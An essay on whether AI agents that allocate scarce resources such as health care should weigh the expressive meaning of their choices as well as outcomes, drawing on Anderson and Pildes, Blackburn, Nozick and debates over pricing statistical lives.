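# Should AI agents weigh the expressive meaning of actions as well as outcomes?

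## What a decision can express, and who does the expressing

Hospitals, insurers, companies and governments often have to choose who gets something that not everyone can have, such as a treatment, a payout or a place to live. Each choice affects the people concerned and also shows an attitude towards them, perhaps respect, solidarity or indifference. People object to the attitude as well as to the result. Philosophers and legal scholars call this attitude the action's expressive meaning. Institutions are starting to hand these choices to AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Should such an agent consider expressive meaning as well as results, or only results?

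The United States already has a case close to this. On 1 January 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began using AI and other tools to check requests for treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud, according to a law firm's briefing, *CMS launches WISeR Model* (DLA Piper, 2026). The scheme covers 15 treatments in six states. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition. Medicare refused him a steroid injection three times, and on the third refusal he learned that AI had made the decision. He recalled thinking, "It's not even another person at the other end?"

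Magnuson complained that he was still in pain and that he felt nobody had dealt with him. The second complaint would make sense even if the refusal had been medically correct. It may also be mistaken, since the scheme's rules require a clinician at the technology company to review every refusal the AI makes. If the company followed the rules, a clinician reviewed the refusal, but Magnuson had no way of knowing that.

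Some writers expect the trouble to spread well beyond single patients. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on designing AI systems and institutions together, predicts that "norm-blind" agents will strain and eventually break informal understandings as they take over roles that people used to fill. To assess that prediction, we first need to know what it means for an action to express something.

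### Expression, causation and communication

*Expressive Theories of Law* (Anderson and Pildes, 2000) was the first general statement of the idea. In Anderson and Pildes's account, an action expresses a state of mind when it manifests that state in a form others could recognise. A shrug can express indifference, and a whisper can express reverence. A law or a budget can also express a state of mind, but it is harder to say whose state of mind it is.

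Expressing a feeling differs from being caused by it. A musician can play music that expresses sadness without feeling sad, because the sadness is in the music. Anderson and Pildes also give the example of lawmakers who deny black citizens the vote. Their law expresses contempt even if none of them feels any and all of them are merely pandering to white voters. A feeling can also cause behavior that does not express it. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement.

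Expression also differs from communication. To communicate an attitude, a person must express it intending others to recognise it, and to do so by recognising that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to steal a purse, but she does not intend to tell anyone about it.

In another of their examples, you find beer bottles on your lawn. If the wind blew them there from the neighbours' bin, you have litter to clear up, but no one has slighted you. If the neighbours tossed them over the fence without a thought, you have the same litter, and their carelessness expresses disregard for you. If they dumped the bottles in plain view to let you know that they are your enemies, they have communicated hostility. Anderson and Pildes call the wrong in the last two cases an expressive harm, meaning a wrong that someone suffers through the attitude an action shows, apart from its material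 effects.

They also distinguish expressing an attitude from professing it, which means claiming to have it. A judge who tells a violent criminal that his crime was horrific, and then lets him go unpunished, has professed condemnation, but the public would doubt that he meant it. Some attitudes can be expressed only through action.

### Who decides what an action means

Anderson and Pildes judge what an action expresses by public standards of meaning, not by what the agent had in mind, so expressive meaning may matter even for machines that have no minds. They describe several ways in which people can express an attitude without realising it. Teenagers who sound a car horn late at night to call a friend show a lack of consideration because they give no thought to the neighbours' sleep. A visitor from another culture may show disrespect by not shaking hands because he doesn't know the custom.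 A book reviewer may read a novel in ways that make its author look simple-minded, out of a contempt she has never noticed in herself. A white hotel guest drops his car keys into the hands of the first black man he sees at the door, taking him for the valet. The man, who is wearing a suit and carrying a briefcase, has every right to feel insulted, however sincerely the guest says he meant no offence.

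The people affected by an action do not settle what it means either. In a case from Memphis, black residents challenged a traffic barrier that closed an all-white neighbourhood to through traffic, most of it black drivers. They testified that they felt insulted and humiliated, but the US Supreme Court found no breach of the Constitution. Anderson and Pildes do not say whether the court judged the facts correctly, though they accept the principle that the reactions of those affected are evidence of what an action means without being decisive. By that standard, Magnuson's outrage is a reason to investigate how the Medicare scheme treats people, but it does not establish what the scheme expresses.

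Anderson and Pildes argue that majority opinion does not settle what an action expresses. Men in American offices once routinely complimented women colleagues on their looks, and most people thought it polite. Anderson and Pildes argue that the habit was insulting even before people generally saw it that way, because men did not treat one another like that at work and the compliments fitted a long practice of keeping women out of responsible posts. On their view, an action's meaning comes from how it fits with a community's other practices and its history. The community need not have recognised that meaning yet, but it must be able to do so by examining itself closely enough.

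This is awkward for anyone who wants software to weigh what actions mean. An agent that learned those meanings from surveys, or from what people generally write, would have accepted the compliments as good manners.

In *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, Simon Blackburn (2001) is sympathetic to the general position but doubts that public standards can settle so much. He argues that an action in a contested case has no single public meaning, only the interpretations that different groups give it, which change over time. Mark Twain's language may have expressed progressive views on race in the nineteenth century, but many readers now find it racist. Which reading matters depends on the purpose, since the older one is relevant to judging Twain and the current one to choosing school books.

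Blackburn adds the logical worry that any single act fits many principles. An honest shopkeeper would give a child the right change, but so would a selfish one who wants to keep customers. We therefore can't infer an attitude from a decision alone. We also need to know which principle governed it, and that is much harder to establish. I think this seriously limits the theory but doesn't defeat it, since plenty of cases are uncontested, such as the hotel guest's, where we can see what is wrong without a theory of interpretation.

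### Deciding by outcomes alone

The main alternative is to leave attitudes out and judge a choice by its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism about acts as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Under its best-known version, classic utilitarianism, people should do whatever produces the greatest total of good minus bad, counting everyone equally. Most people think that having promised is itself a reason to keep one's word, for example, but a classic utilitarian thinks that breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects, such as the unhappiness of the person let down.

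According to PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism*, consequentialists share a two-step procedure, despite their many other disagreements. They rank outcomes, then judge actions by that ranking. An outcome-only decision maker is a person or system that follows such a procedure in practice, ranking options solely by their expected results.

People who work on AI often link consequentialism with maximising expected utility, which means giving each possible outcome a number and choosing the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. But an agent can maximise expected utility without being consequentialist. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, notes an argument that a utility function can also implement a moral theory much like one based on duties. An agent that maximises a score can therefore take meaning into account if the score includes it.

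### A health authority with £6 million

An invented example will make the choice concrete. A health authority gives an AI agent £6 million and three options.

| Option | What the money pays for | Expected deaths prevented | What happens to the six patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Screening | 10 | Their treatment stops and they die |
| B | Continued treatment for six known patients | 6 | They live |
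| C | Screening, with a tenth of the budget kept for the six patients' end-of-life care and for meetings with their doctors | 9 | They die, with that care and those meetings |

"Expected" deaths are calculated from probabilities. If screening reached 20,000 people and cut each one's risk of dying by 1 in 2,000, it would prevent 10 expected deaths, but nobody would ever find out who had been saved. The six patients, by contrast, are particular people whom their doctors know by name.

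An agent that counts only deaths chooses A, which leads to one fewer expected death than C and four fewer than B. An agent that also counts comfort and distress will give C some credit, but C matches A only if the £600,000 it spends on the six does as much good as preventing one expected death.

Under A, the authority ends the six's treatment and offers nothing in its place. Doctors normally keep caring for people they cannot cure, so A looks like abandonment. A reasonable reply is that the agent did count the six and gave each of their deaths the same weight as any other. On this reading, A expresses equal regard for everyone, including ten people who cannot plead their case because no one knows who they are.

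Choosing B honors the authority's commitment to people already in its care. But the people who would have gained from screening might take it as a sign that identifiable people's lives matter more than others'.

C is the hard case. The six die, as they do under A, and one more death is expected among everyone else. Anyone who prefers C must think that giving each patient £100,000 of care and conversation is worth that additional death. A cheaper plan would be to choose A and send the six a letter of regret, but the letter would only profess concern, much as the lenient judge professed condemnation, whereas C gives up something for them. Blackburn would expect people to differ on whether C expresses respect or an authority's wish to feel better about itself. The allocation alone would not help to settle this, but records of what the agent considered and what the authority told the six would.

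### Predicting, weighing and showing

The agent might respond to this in three ways, and a person could sensibly want one and not another.

It might predict how people will react, such as whether the families will protest if the authority chooses A, or whether fewer people will come for screening next year because they have stopped trusting the service. An agent that weighs only outcomes has to ask these factual questions too, because people's reactions are outcomes. The authority can later check whether the predictions were right.

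The agent might weigh what the choice means, treating the abandonment of the six as a reason against A even if they never learned there was another option and nobody protested. That reason can't come from a forecast, so someone has to judge what A expresses and how much it matters. The authority might want its board to make that judgment and the agent only to forecast.

Or the agent might show an attitude itself, in how it decides or in the letter it writes to a patient. It could do this without predicting or weighing anything, as the teenagers did with their horn. It could also weigh meaning well and still have no respect of its own to show.

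Whether a machine can express an attitude depends partly on how strictly we define "express". Blackburn points out that nobody can reveal a state of mind that does not exist. He also notes a looser usage, in which a person who calls something wonderful expresses admiration for it even while privately detesting it. A machine can express contempt or concern in this looser sense without having either. In the strict sense, someone must hold the attitude, and the obvious candidate is the institution, if groups can hold attitudes.

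*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) compares AI systems to hostile architecture, such as benches built so that no one can sleep on them. Such a bench manifests a lack of respect for homeless people, even though it has no attitude towards them. The paper makes the same point about vision software that fails to recognise people with dark skin as human beings. In both cases, it is natural to blame whoever ordered or approved the bench or software.

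Philosophers have debated the related problem of machine speech. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* treats a machine's messages as proxy speech, for which law or convention can assign responsibility. A letter from the agent to one of the six would then be the authority's letter, and the authority would be responsible for its tone. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* rejects this solution, arguing that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots without attributing what they say to the chatbots themselves. If that is right, a patient who writes back is dealing with the agent, even if the letter came on the authority's letterhead.

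A more radical view is that there is no meaning to attribute. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions are needed to fix what words mean on a given occasion, and that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, do not supply them. Even if that is true of the letter, it does not follow that the £6 million allocation is meaningless. Anderson and Pildes derive an allocation's meaning from how it fits with a community's practices, including what doctors ordinarily owe the dying, and those practices do not change when a machine moves the money.

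## The view that right action depends on the attitudes it expresses

Anderson and Pildes think that what makes an action morally right is whether it expresses the attitudes we ought to have towards people. This goes further than saying that an allocation expresses something, which someone could accept while thinking it irrelevant to whether the allocation is right. They start from the thought that most of what we morally ought to do, we ought to do for people's sake. If people are what matters, we need to know how to value them, and valuing someone means having certain attitudes towards them.

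Moral theories differ on which attitudes our actions should express. Kant thought we owe everyone respect. Writers on the ethics of care emphasise love and concern for those close to us, while virtue ethicists add gratitude, consideration and admiration for the people who deserve them. Anderson and Pildes want to explain how any such attitude should guide what we do, without choosing between these views.

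### From attitudes to reasons

An attitude toward a person, as they use the word, is a set of dispositions to notice facts about that person, respond to them emotionally, think about them and act on them. If a mother sees her toddler poking a key into an electrical socket, her alarm makes that fact an urgent reason for her to step in. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her does not love her. People express an attitude through action when they act on the reasons it gives them.

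Their basic principle is therefore "Act in ways that express the right attitudes toward persons." To apply it, we need expressive norms, which are rules of the form "Take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A." For example, one norm of parental love is to take a child's needs as a reason to look after her, and one norm of democratic equality is not to take the goal of subordinating a racial group as a reason for classifying people by race.

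They adapt their main example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Suppose your mother is in hospital and you stay away because you have a contagious illness and might infect her. That is permissible and perhaps required. If you stay away because you find hospitals unpleasant, you are being callous, although you have done the same thing. The act is therefore not objectionable by itself. Neither is the goal of avoiding unpleasantness, since nobody would blame you for turning off the television for that reason. The wrong lies in treating your own discomfort as a good enough reason not to visit your mother.

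A flat rule against staying away would miss this, because it would also condemn someone who stays away because they are contagious. The example is weaker against people who judge actions by their results, since they can point out that only one of the two absences protects the mother from infection. To remove that difference, suppose you are contagious but stay away only because hospitals are unpleasant. Your mother is as lonely and as safe as if you had stayed away for her sake. Anderson and Pildes would still call this callous, though they accept that you ought not to have visited.

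A critic could use that concession to argue that if you did what you ought to have done, perhaps the callousness is a fault in you and not in your action. An AI agent with no character to criticise could not then be faulted. The best reply is that the mother, if she found out why you had stayed away, would have a legitimate complaint about how you had treated her. Telling her that she might have caught something would not answer it.

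### Why expression is not the goal

Anderson and Pildes treat their principle as a constraint on how we pursue other goals, not as an instruction to produce as much respect and concern as possible. They compare it to the rules of grammar, which constrain us while we are talking about something else. Nobody speaks in order to increase the number of grammatical sentences. Similarly, a benevolent person's goal is to help other people, not to be benevolent. A son who visits his mother in order to be a caring son is thinking about himself when he should be thinking about her.

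So an agent that scored each option for the respect it showed, and then maximised the total, would not be following their theory. It would have to insult one patient whenever that prevented two similar insults elsewhere. It might also favour conspicuous gestures over useful help.

Consequences still matter under the theory, and Anderson and Pildes call it absurd to think otherwise. We show people respect or love largely by trying to bring about things that are good for them, so ignoring what will happen to them is one way of not caring. Under the theory, consequences matter because people matter, and the consequences that count are those that would concern anyone who cared about the people affected. We should pursue good consequences, as long as we do so in ways compatible with caring about people properly.

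Anderson and Pildes think expressive harms and other harms enter our deliberations at different points, so they refuse to add the two together and choose the option with the smallest total. First we make sure that we are acting on principles that express the right attitudes. Then we apply those principles, which direct us to look after people's health, money and freedom.

Anderson and Pildes say in a footnote that a fuller statement of a norm would include conditions. A goal might justify an action only if the action had no side effects that ought to weigh decisively against it. Outcomes would then count within the norm itself, which partly addresses the worry that the view may seem to let a small slight rule out an action that would save thousands of people. But they don't say how bad a side effect must be to count as decisive.

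### How a group can hold an attitude

A health authority is not a person, so we need to know what it would mean for one to respect anybody. Anderson and Pildes take their answer from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. After a snowstorm, neighbours on a street might each start digging. They may all know what the others are doing, and even coordinate so that nobody blows snow onto a patch someone else has cleared. They still aren't digging together, because any of them could stop and the others would have no right to demand that they continue. Once they agree to clear the street, each owes it to the rest to do a share. They are then a "we", which Anderson and Pildes call a collective agent.

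Their general definition is that a group has a belief, purpose or attitude if and only if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. The members need not have the attitude themselves. Suppose every member of a block association dislikes one resident, but they have agreed, for the sake of neighbourliness, to keep personal dislikes out of the association's decisions. If the association invites him to its parties and treats him well, it is friendly towards him although none of its members is. Blackburn accepts this part of the account, and adds that a court can express the belief that a defendant is innocent even when every member privately thinks him guilty.

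The association's friendliness consists in its members following its rule about reasons. An institution could respect people in the same way, even if no one in it felt warmly toward them.

Blackburn does find a contradiction, however. On Gilbert's fuller definition, the members of a group must openly express their willingness to accept a belief together, and they must all know that they have done so. A group therefore can't have an attitude without knowing it, but Anderson and Pildes also hold that an action can express an attitude its agent has never noticed. To resolve this, Blackburn suggests that a group is committed to an unspoken principle if it could not credibly stand by what it has openly said without accepting that principle too.

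### When the state wrongs someone by what it expresses

Anderson and Pildes believe American courts already reason in this way. In 1970, Richmond, Virginia, was 52% black. The city then annexed surrounding land, which reduced the figure to 42%. At the time, the whole city voted for all nine council members, which made it hard for black voters to elect anyone if people voted along racial lines. Richmond then switched to electing members from separate wards, four of which had large black majorities. In *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the new system had no discriminatory effect, because it gave black voters power in proportion to their numbers.

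The Court nevertheless sent the case back to the lower courts to find out why the city had annexed the land. If the purpose had been to discriminate against black residents, the annexation would be invalid whatever its effects. The Court wrote that an action taken for that purpose "has no legitimacy at all under our Constitution or under the statute". The reasoning resembles the hospital example, since the lawfulness of the annexation depended on the city's reason for it.

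Anderson and Pildes consider this one of the purest statements of the expressive view in the case law. It is somewhat less pure than that, because the judges were partly applying the wording of the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits changes with a discriminatory purpose as well as those with a discriminatory effect. The Court also confined the ruling to annexations in 2000, by a vote of five to four.

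The state can wrong people without being hostile to them. Suppose a state rations petrol in a shortage by letting drivers fill up on alternate days. It could divide them by odd and even number plates or, just as conveniently, by race. If every group got equal access, dividing drivers by race would leave nobody with less petrol and would not brand anyone as inferior. Anderson and Pildes expect courts to strike it down anyway, and they think the deeper reason is that the state would be using race too casually. An AI agent told to shorten the queues would have no reason to prefer number plates, unless it predicted that dividing drivers by race would make people angry.

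An expressive theory has to explain why an insult matters if it does no damage. Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, notes that two other legal scholars had criticised Anderson and Pildes for explaining their theory without justifying it, and he tries to supply the justification. He imagines a racist and antisemitic king, Rex, who stamps the official papers of his black and Jewish subjects, fines them for walking in the parks and proclaims their inferiority. Everyone in the kingdom thinks Rex is an idiot, and nobody's reputation or self-esteem suffers. A private fund repays the fines. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, whose critique Anderson and Pildes were answering, argues that inferior legal status is harmful only through effects such as lost money, reputation or self-esteem. On his view, Rex's subjects seem to have nothing to complain about.

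Koppelman argues that an action can insult someone without hurting them, and gives the example of Thurgood Marshall, a black Supreme Court justice. Some tourists who had wandered into the justices' private lift took Marshall for the operator and asked for the first floor. He played along and enjoyed telling the story for years afterwards. The mistake doesn't seem to have hurt him, but the tourists had still insulted him and had good reason to be embarrassed. Following Rousseau and Hegel, Koppelman argues that the desire for recognition is central to human life and can't be treated as one preference among others, like a taste for chocolate ice cream.

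Anderson and Pildes give their own argument against considering only the effects on the victim. If hurt feelings were all that mattered, the state could humiliate anyone thick-skinned enough not to be hurt, and hypersensitive people could get a law struck down by being upset about it.

These arguments make a good case that people can be wronged without being damaged. They don't show how much weight such a wrong should have against someone's life, because nobody's life is at stake in the examples of Rex's kingdom and Marshall's lift. Koppelman also concedes that, in a sense, we could treat recognition as a good consequence, which would bring his position closer to the one he attacks.

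### Whose attitude an AI agent's choice expresses

Anderson and Pildes were writing about people who act for groups, but their account leaves room for software. A group can settle in advance whose word will count as its own. The neighbours in the snow could empower a few block leaders to make commitments for everyone, and a group can authorise a spokesperson to state its beliefs. Members of Congress accept that a committee's official report on a bill carries more weight than what other members say about it.

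A health authority could do the same by resolving that an AI agent's allocations will stand as the authority's decisions. Its members could jointly commit to abide by what the agent decides. The agent need not join the "we" for this to work, and it is hard to see how it could, because members owe it to one another to do their part and can complain when someone stops.

That makes the allocation the authority's act. To know which attitude it expresses, we need to know the reasons behind it. Suppose the board instructs the agent to prevent as many deaths as possible and to consider nothing else. The board has then excluded whatever it owes to patients already in its care. By Blackburn's test, it has committed itself to the principle that abandoning them doesn't count against an option, unless it has arranged for someone else to look after them. The allocation expresses the board's attitude even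 if every member is privately distressed by it.

The case is harder when the agent acts on a consideration that nobody chose. It may have learned to give lower priority to patients who complain, because complaints take up staff time. The board never agreed to this, so on Gilbert's definition the authority has no hostile attitude towards people who complain, but it may still have shown them disregard. A board that never checks what its agent treats as a reason is being thoughtless, much like the teenagers with their car horn. If the board discovers the pattern and leaves it in place, it has accepted complaining as a reason to give patients lower priority.

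Koppelman would not require the board to accept it first. He thinks Anderson and Pildes weaken their position by relying on Gilbert. He argues that a law that would not have passed without the legislators' racism should be invalid, even if each legislator acted separately and unconsciously. But this test depends on the attitudes of the people who made the decision, and the agent may have no attitude, only a learned statistical association between complaints and costs. The expressive theory therefore supports holding an institution responsible for its instructions and its negligence, but it is less useful when a careful board misses something that its software has learned.

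### Meaning as a kind of utility

Robert Nozick gave meaning a different role in decisions. Ordinary decision theory values an action by what it is likely to cause. In his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick argued that an action can also take on some of the value of what it symbolises. He called this symbolic utility.

His book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) includes it in a formula for the overall value of an action A:

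DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

DV stands for decision value. CEU is the expected value of what the action would cause, EEU is the expected value of what it would be evidence for, and SU is the action's symbolic utility. Each W is a weight. A rational person chooses the action with the highest DV.

In an example of Nozick's that resembles the health authority's problem, people will spend more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent one death through safety measures. On the view he cites, this is partly because of what it would mean to leave a known person to die. To compare the authority's options, we can count each expected death prevented as one unit and leave out the evidential term. Screening alone (A) then scores 10, continued treatment (B) 6, and screening with end-of-life care (C) 9. If A has no symbolic value, C beats A when the weighted symbolic value of standing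 by the six through end-of-life care is more than 1 unit, and B beats A when that of continuing their treatment is more than 4. For B to beat C as well, its weighted symbolic value must be more than 3 units higher than C's.

Nozick thought symbolic utility could not be included in the usual calculation of expected utility, because it does not shrink in line with probability. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and may not symbolise the goal at all. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) draws a parallel between symbolic utility and the propositions that Frank Ramsey called ethically non-neutral, roughly those whose truth matters to a person in itself. Ramsey had to recognise such propositions to build his theory of utility.

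Anderson and Pildes cite Nozick as an ally, but his proposal differs from theirs. His formula weighs symbolic value against deaths, so enough of either can outweigh any amount of the other. Under an expressive norm, by contrast, a goal that is not an acceptable reason for an action does not become one because the action would achieve more of it.

Nozick's symbols also get their value from what matters to the person choosing. Washing your hands may symbolise freedom from guilt to you and nothing to anyone else, and men have died in duels to preserve their honour. Nozick admitted that symbolic meanings can be bad and that his theory does not distinguish the good ones from the bad. Anderson and Pildes, by contrast, start from the attitudes we ought to have towards other people.

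Nozick warns that people may cling to a policy for what it symbolises even after strong evidence that it doesn't work, and he suggests that this is true of some measures against drugs. He thinks a rational person would then look for another action that symbolises almost as much and does less damage. If the health authority were attached to B for what it symbolises, it might reason this way and choose C instead.

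### Disputed meanings and conflicting attitudes

Blackburn uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit to develop his doubts about inferring an attitude from a decision. In the example, three editors will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly.

| Editor | Original? | Important? | Scholarly? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
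| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a journal's three editors all vote to reject a paper about the philosopher Jacques Derrida, and its author concludes that the journal thinks work on Derrida is unimportant. That would explain the decision, but two of the three editors think the paper is important. The author could just as well conclude that the journal found the paper unoriginal or unscholarly, but a majority would reject those explanations too. If the editors vote only on whether to publish, there is no fact about which of these judgments the journal made.

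Anderson and Pildes accept that people will argue about meanings, but they think these arguments are a normal part of politics and law. The Supreme Court has objected to some oddly shaped voting districts, drawn mainly by race, because it believes they express the idea that political identity is racial. Anderson and Pildes say the law would presumably change if lawyers could persuade the Court that these districts bring people together. They also argue that weighing consequences is no easier, because a judge may have to compare one state's environmental gains with another state's commercial losses, and judges know more about politicians' purposes than about how to make such comparisons.

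This reply is a fair defense of judges, who hear both sides and publish their reasons. It doesn't help much with an agent that, like the editors, issues only a verdict. An institution can avoid the editors' problem by settling its reasons before reaching a verdict and recording them, which is roughly what Pettit recommends for groups.

I find the problem of conflicting attitudes more serious. The authority ought to be loyal to the six patients, and it ought to have equal concern for the people whom screening would save. Both attitudes are right, but they favour different options. Anderson and Pildes acknowledge that their theory is formal. It describes the shape of moral constraints, and their content has to come from elsewhere, such as a constitution or a moral theory. But they also rule out putting everything on one scale, the most obvious way to settle a conflict.

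Defenders of this view could reduce conflicts by making the norms more specific. The norm "Be loyal to your patients" constantly conflicts with equal concern. Replacing it with "Do not take savings as a reason to withdraw all care from a patient" would make conflicts much less frequent, because the authority could then stop an expensive treatment. Some conflicts would remain, and the theory does not rank the competing norms in those cases.

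### The verdict on the health authority

Preventing deaths is a good reason to pay for screening, but under A the authority also treats it as a reason to leave the six without any care. That is wrong on the most natural reading of the theory. A defender of A will answer that the money for their care would prevent one more expected death if spent on screening, and that refusing to spend it on the six shows concern for whoever would have died. Proponents of the theory can't dismiss this answer, because concern for that person is also a right attitude.

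The case against A would be stronger if C were cheaper. Anderson and Pildes observe that even token compensation can matter to people, because by paying it the state acknowledges that it is doing them serious harm for a justifiable end. Perhaps £60,000 would pay for decent end-of-life care and proper conversations with doctors. At the authority's rate of £600,000 for each expected death prevented, the same money would otherwise prevent a tenth of an expected death. The theory supports looking after the six, but it doesn't require spending a tenth of the budget on them.

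B is acceptable if the authority chooses it out of loyalty to its patients, but not if it does so because six known people could embarrass it in the newspapers. Unless the authority has promised to continue the treatment, B and C both satisfy the norm against abandoning patients. The choice then depends on consequences, and C is expected to prevent three more deaths than B.

So the theory favours C, as long as the authority chooses it for the right reason. An authority that paid for the same care only to keep the families quiet would still wrong the six, even though they would be no worse off.

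## The objection that cost-benefit analysis values lives in the wrong way

If screening prevents one expected death for every £600,000 spent, the health authority has something that looks like a price for a life. Governments openly use such prices. Officials often decide whether a safety rule is worth having by using cost-benefit analysis, which compares options by putting their gains and losses, including risks to life, on one money scale. Kelman, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an ethical critique of the method, attributes to its supporters a strong presumption against any act whose benefits do not outweigh its costs. Some critics think the method is wrong whatever result it gives, because pricing a risk to someone's life is already a poor way to treat them. If they are right, an AI agent that ranks options by a score might be open to the same criticism.

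### How a risk to life gets a price

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from a hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, to prevent that one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. If nothing else were at stake, a rule that removed the hazard would pass a cost-benefit test at any cost below $10 million.

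The $10 million figure in the example is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, and it comes from people who don't know which of them will die. None of them has agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would refuse to die for any sum.

Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life from wages, as Viscusi (2015) explains in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. If workers receive an extra $910 a year for jobs with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for the one death expected among them that year. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

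When courts compensate a family for a death, they use figures much lower than the value of a statistical life, because they are mainly replacing the income the dead person would have earned. Viscusi puts the value of a statistical life at about ten times a worker's lost earnings. Car companies once used the court figures to decide how safe to make their cars, and the results still affect how people think about cost-benefit analysis.

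### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson, who later wrote *Expressive Theories of Law* with Richard Pildes, makes a deeper objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that goods differ in how we ought to value them as well as in how much. We respect people and love our friends, but we merely use a hammer, and prices suit things we use. A dinner guest who leaves £50 on the table for his host misunderstands the friendship, and he would still misunderstand it if he left £100. By the same reasoning, an agency that doubled its value of a statistical life would still be valuing lives in the wrong way.

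Anderson also doubts that wages for dangerous jobs reveal the price workers put on their own lives. A father who takes such a job to feed his children may be showing how seriously he takes his duty to them, without having put any price on his life. And although he chose to take his risk, an agency may apply his wage premium to people living downwind of a factory, who were never asked to accept theirs.

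In their book *Priceless*, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling object to both the practice and the principle of cost-benefit analysis. *Your Money or Your Life*, a hostile review in The New Republic, reports their view that cost-benefit analysis is a pseudo-science that favours powerful industries, and that deaths are not mere "costs". They would replace it with a precautionary principle, under which regulators would act before the science was certain and would try to be fair to current and future generations.

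Defenders reply that governments put a price on lives even when they refuse to state one. Viscusi borrows an example from Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, of a rule that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years. A government that adopts the rule spends $250 million for each life saved, and one that rejects it has set a limit on what it will spend. If officials who avoid the calculation end up protecting people at $200,000 a life, when those people would gladly have paid more for their own protection, it is hard to see how avoiding it shows them respect.

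In *Accounting for the Human Cost* (The New York Review of Books, 2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis, accepts that it can seem "bloodless" but presents it as a corrective to the lobbying, ideology and bias that vagueness helps. Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend it more modestly, as a rough procedure for finding out which policies make people better off, and leave officials free to consider rights and fairness separately. Their defense concedes a good deal to Anderson, since it no longer treats a price as the right way to value a person. Her objection still applies to officials or machines that consider only the result of the calculation.

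Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing two pollutants, ozone and fine particles, in an analysis of new rules for gas turbines. When the agency proposed the rules in 2024, it had valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

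The agency's reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", not that lives are priceless. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the claim about precision. The agency still states costs in dollars. EPA (2026) itemises the cost of building a gas power plant, including $700,000 for the land under a smaller one. It gives the effect on pollution in tons, estimating that by 2032 the final rule will cut nitrogen oxide emissions by between 15 and 296 tons a year.

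Ackerman and Heinzerling wanted officials to give health more weight by describing it in its own terms. They did not ask for an analysis with dollars on one side and tons on the other, where readers have to guess how much weight health received. Other people can still supply the missing dollar values. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the air-quality losses from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

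### A price as a statement

The value of a statistical life can express an attitude, and American officials have argued over it on those terms. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and furniture, told its staff to test their results with the value for children set at $26 million, twice the value for adults. Commissioner Richard Trumka treated the number as a declaration of how much he cared, welcoming the change in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives* by writing "I value children's lives a great deal".

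The Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it objected that the doubling rested on only four surveys of what people said they would pay, with respondents such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The surveys asked about deaths from illness, not from dangerous products. The rule would also have halved the value of a person's life on their eighteenth birthday. The Commission added that the doubling could look like a way of inflating benefits to get rules passed.

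It also observed that it could still give children priority openly, when it chose which hazards to tackle first, without placing "a thumb on the benefit-cost scale". This is close to the division that Adler and Posner recommend, in which the calculation estimates costs and benefits, and officials then say what else matters to them and take responsibility for it.

But the single value that the Commission went back to is not a neutral measurement either. What people will pay to avoid a risk depends heavily on their income, so an agency that followed the method strictly would spend more on protecting the rich. Agencies don't do this. They also don't give older people a lower value, after the outcry in 2003 when the EPA applied what became known as a "senior discount" to people over 65. Using one figure for everyone makes little sense as economics, but it is easy to understand as a way of showing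 equal regard. The calculation therefore already includes an expressive norm, though few people notice it.

Whether to go further and count a poor person's dollar for more than a rich person's remains a matter of party politics. Viscusi (2025) reports that the Trump administration revoked Biden-era federal guidance that included a scheme for weighting costs and benefits by whom they affect.

### The Pinto memo

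In 1972 a car rear-ended a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and seriously injuring her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The court later cut this to $3.5 million.

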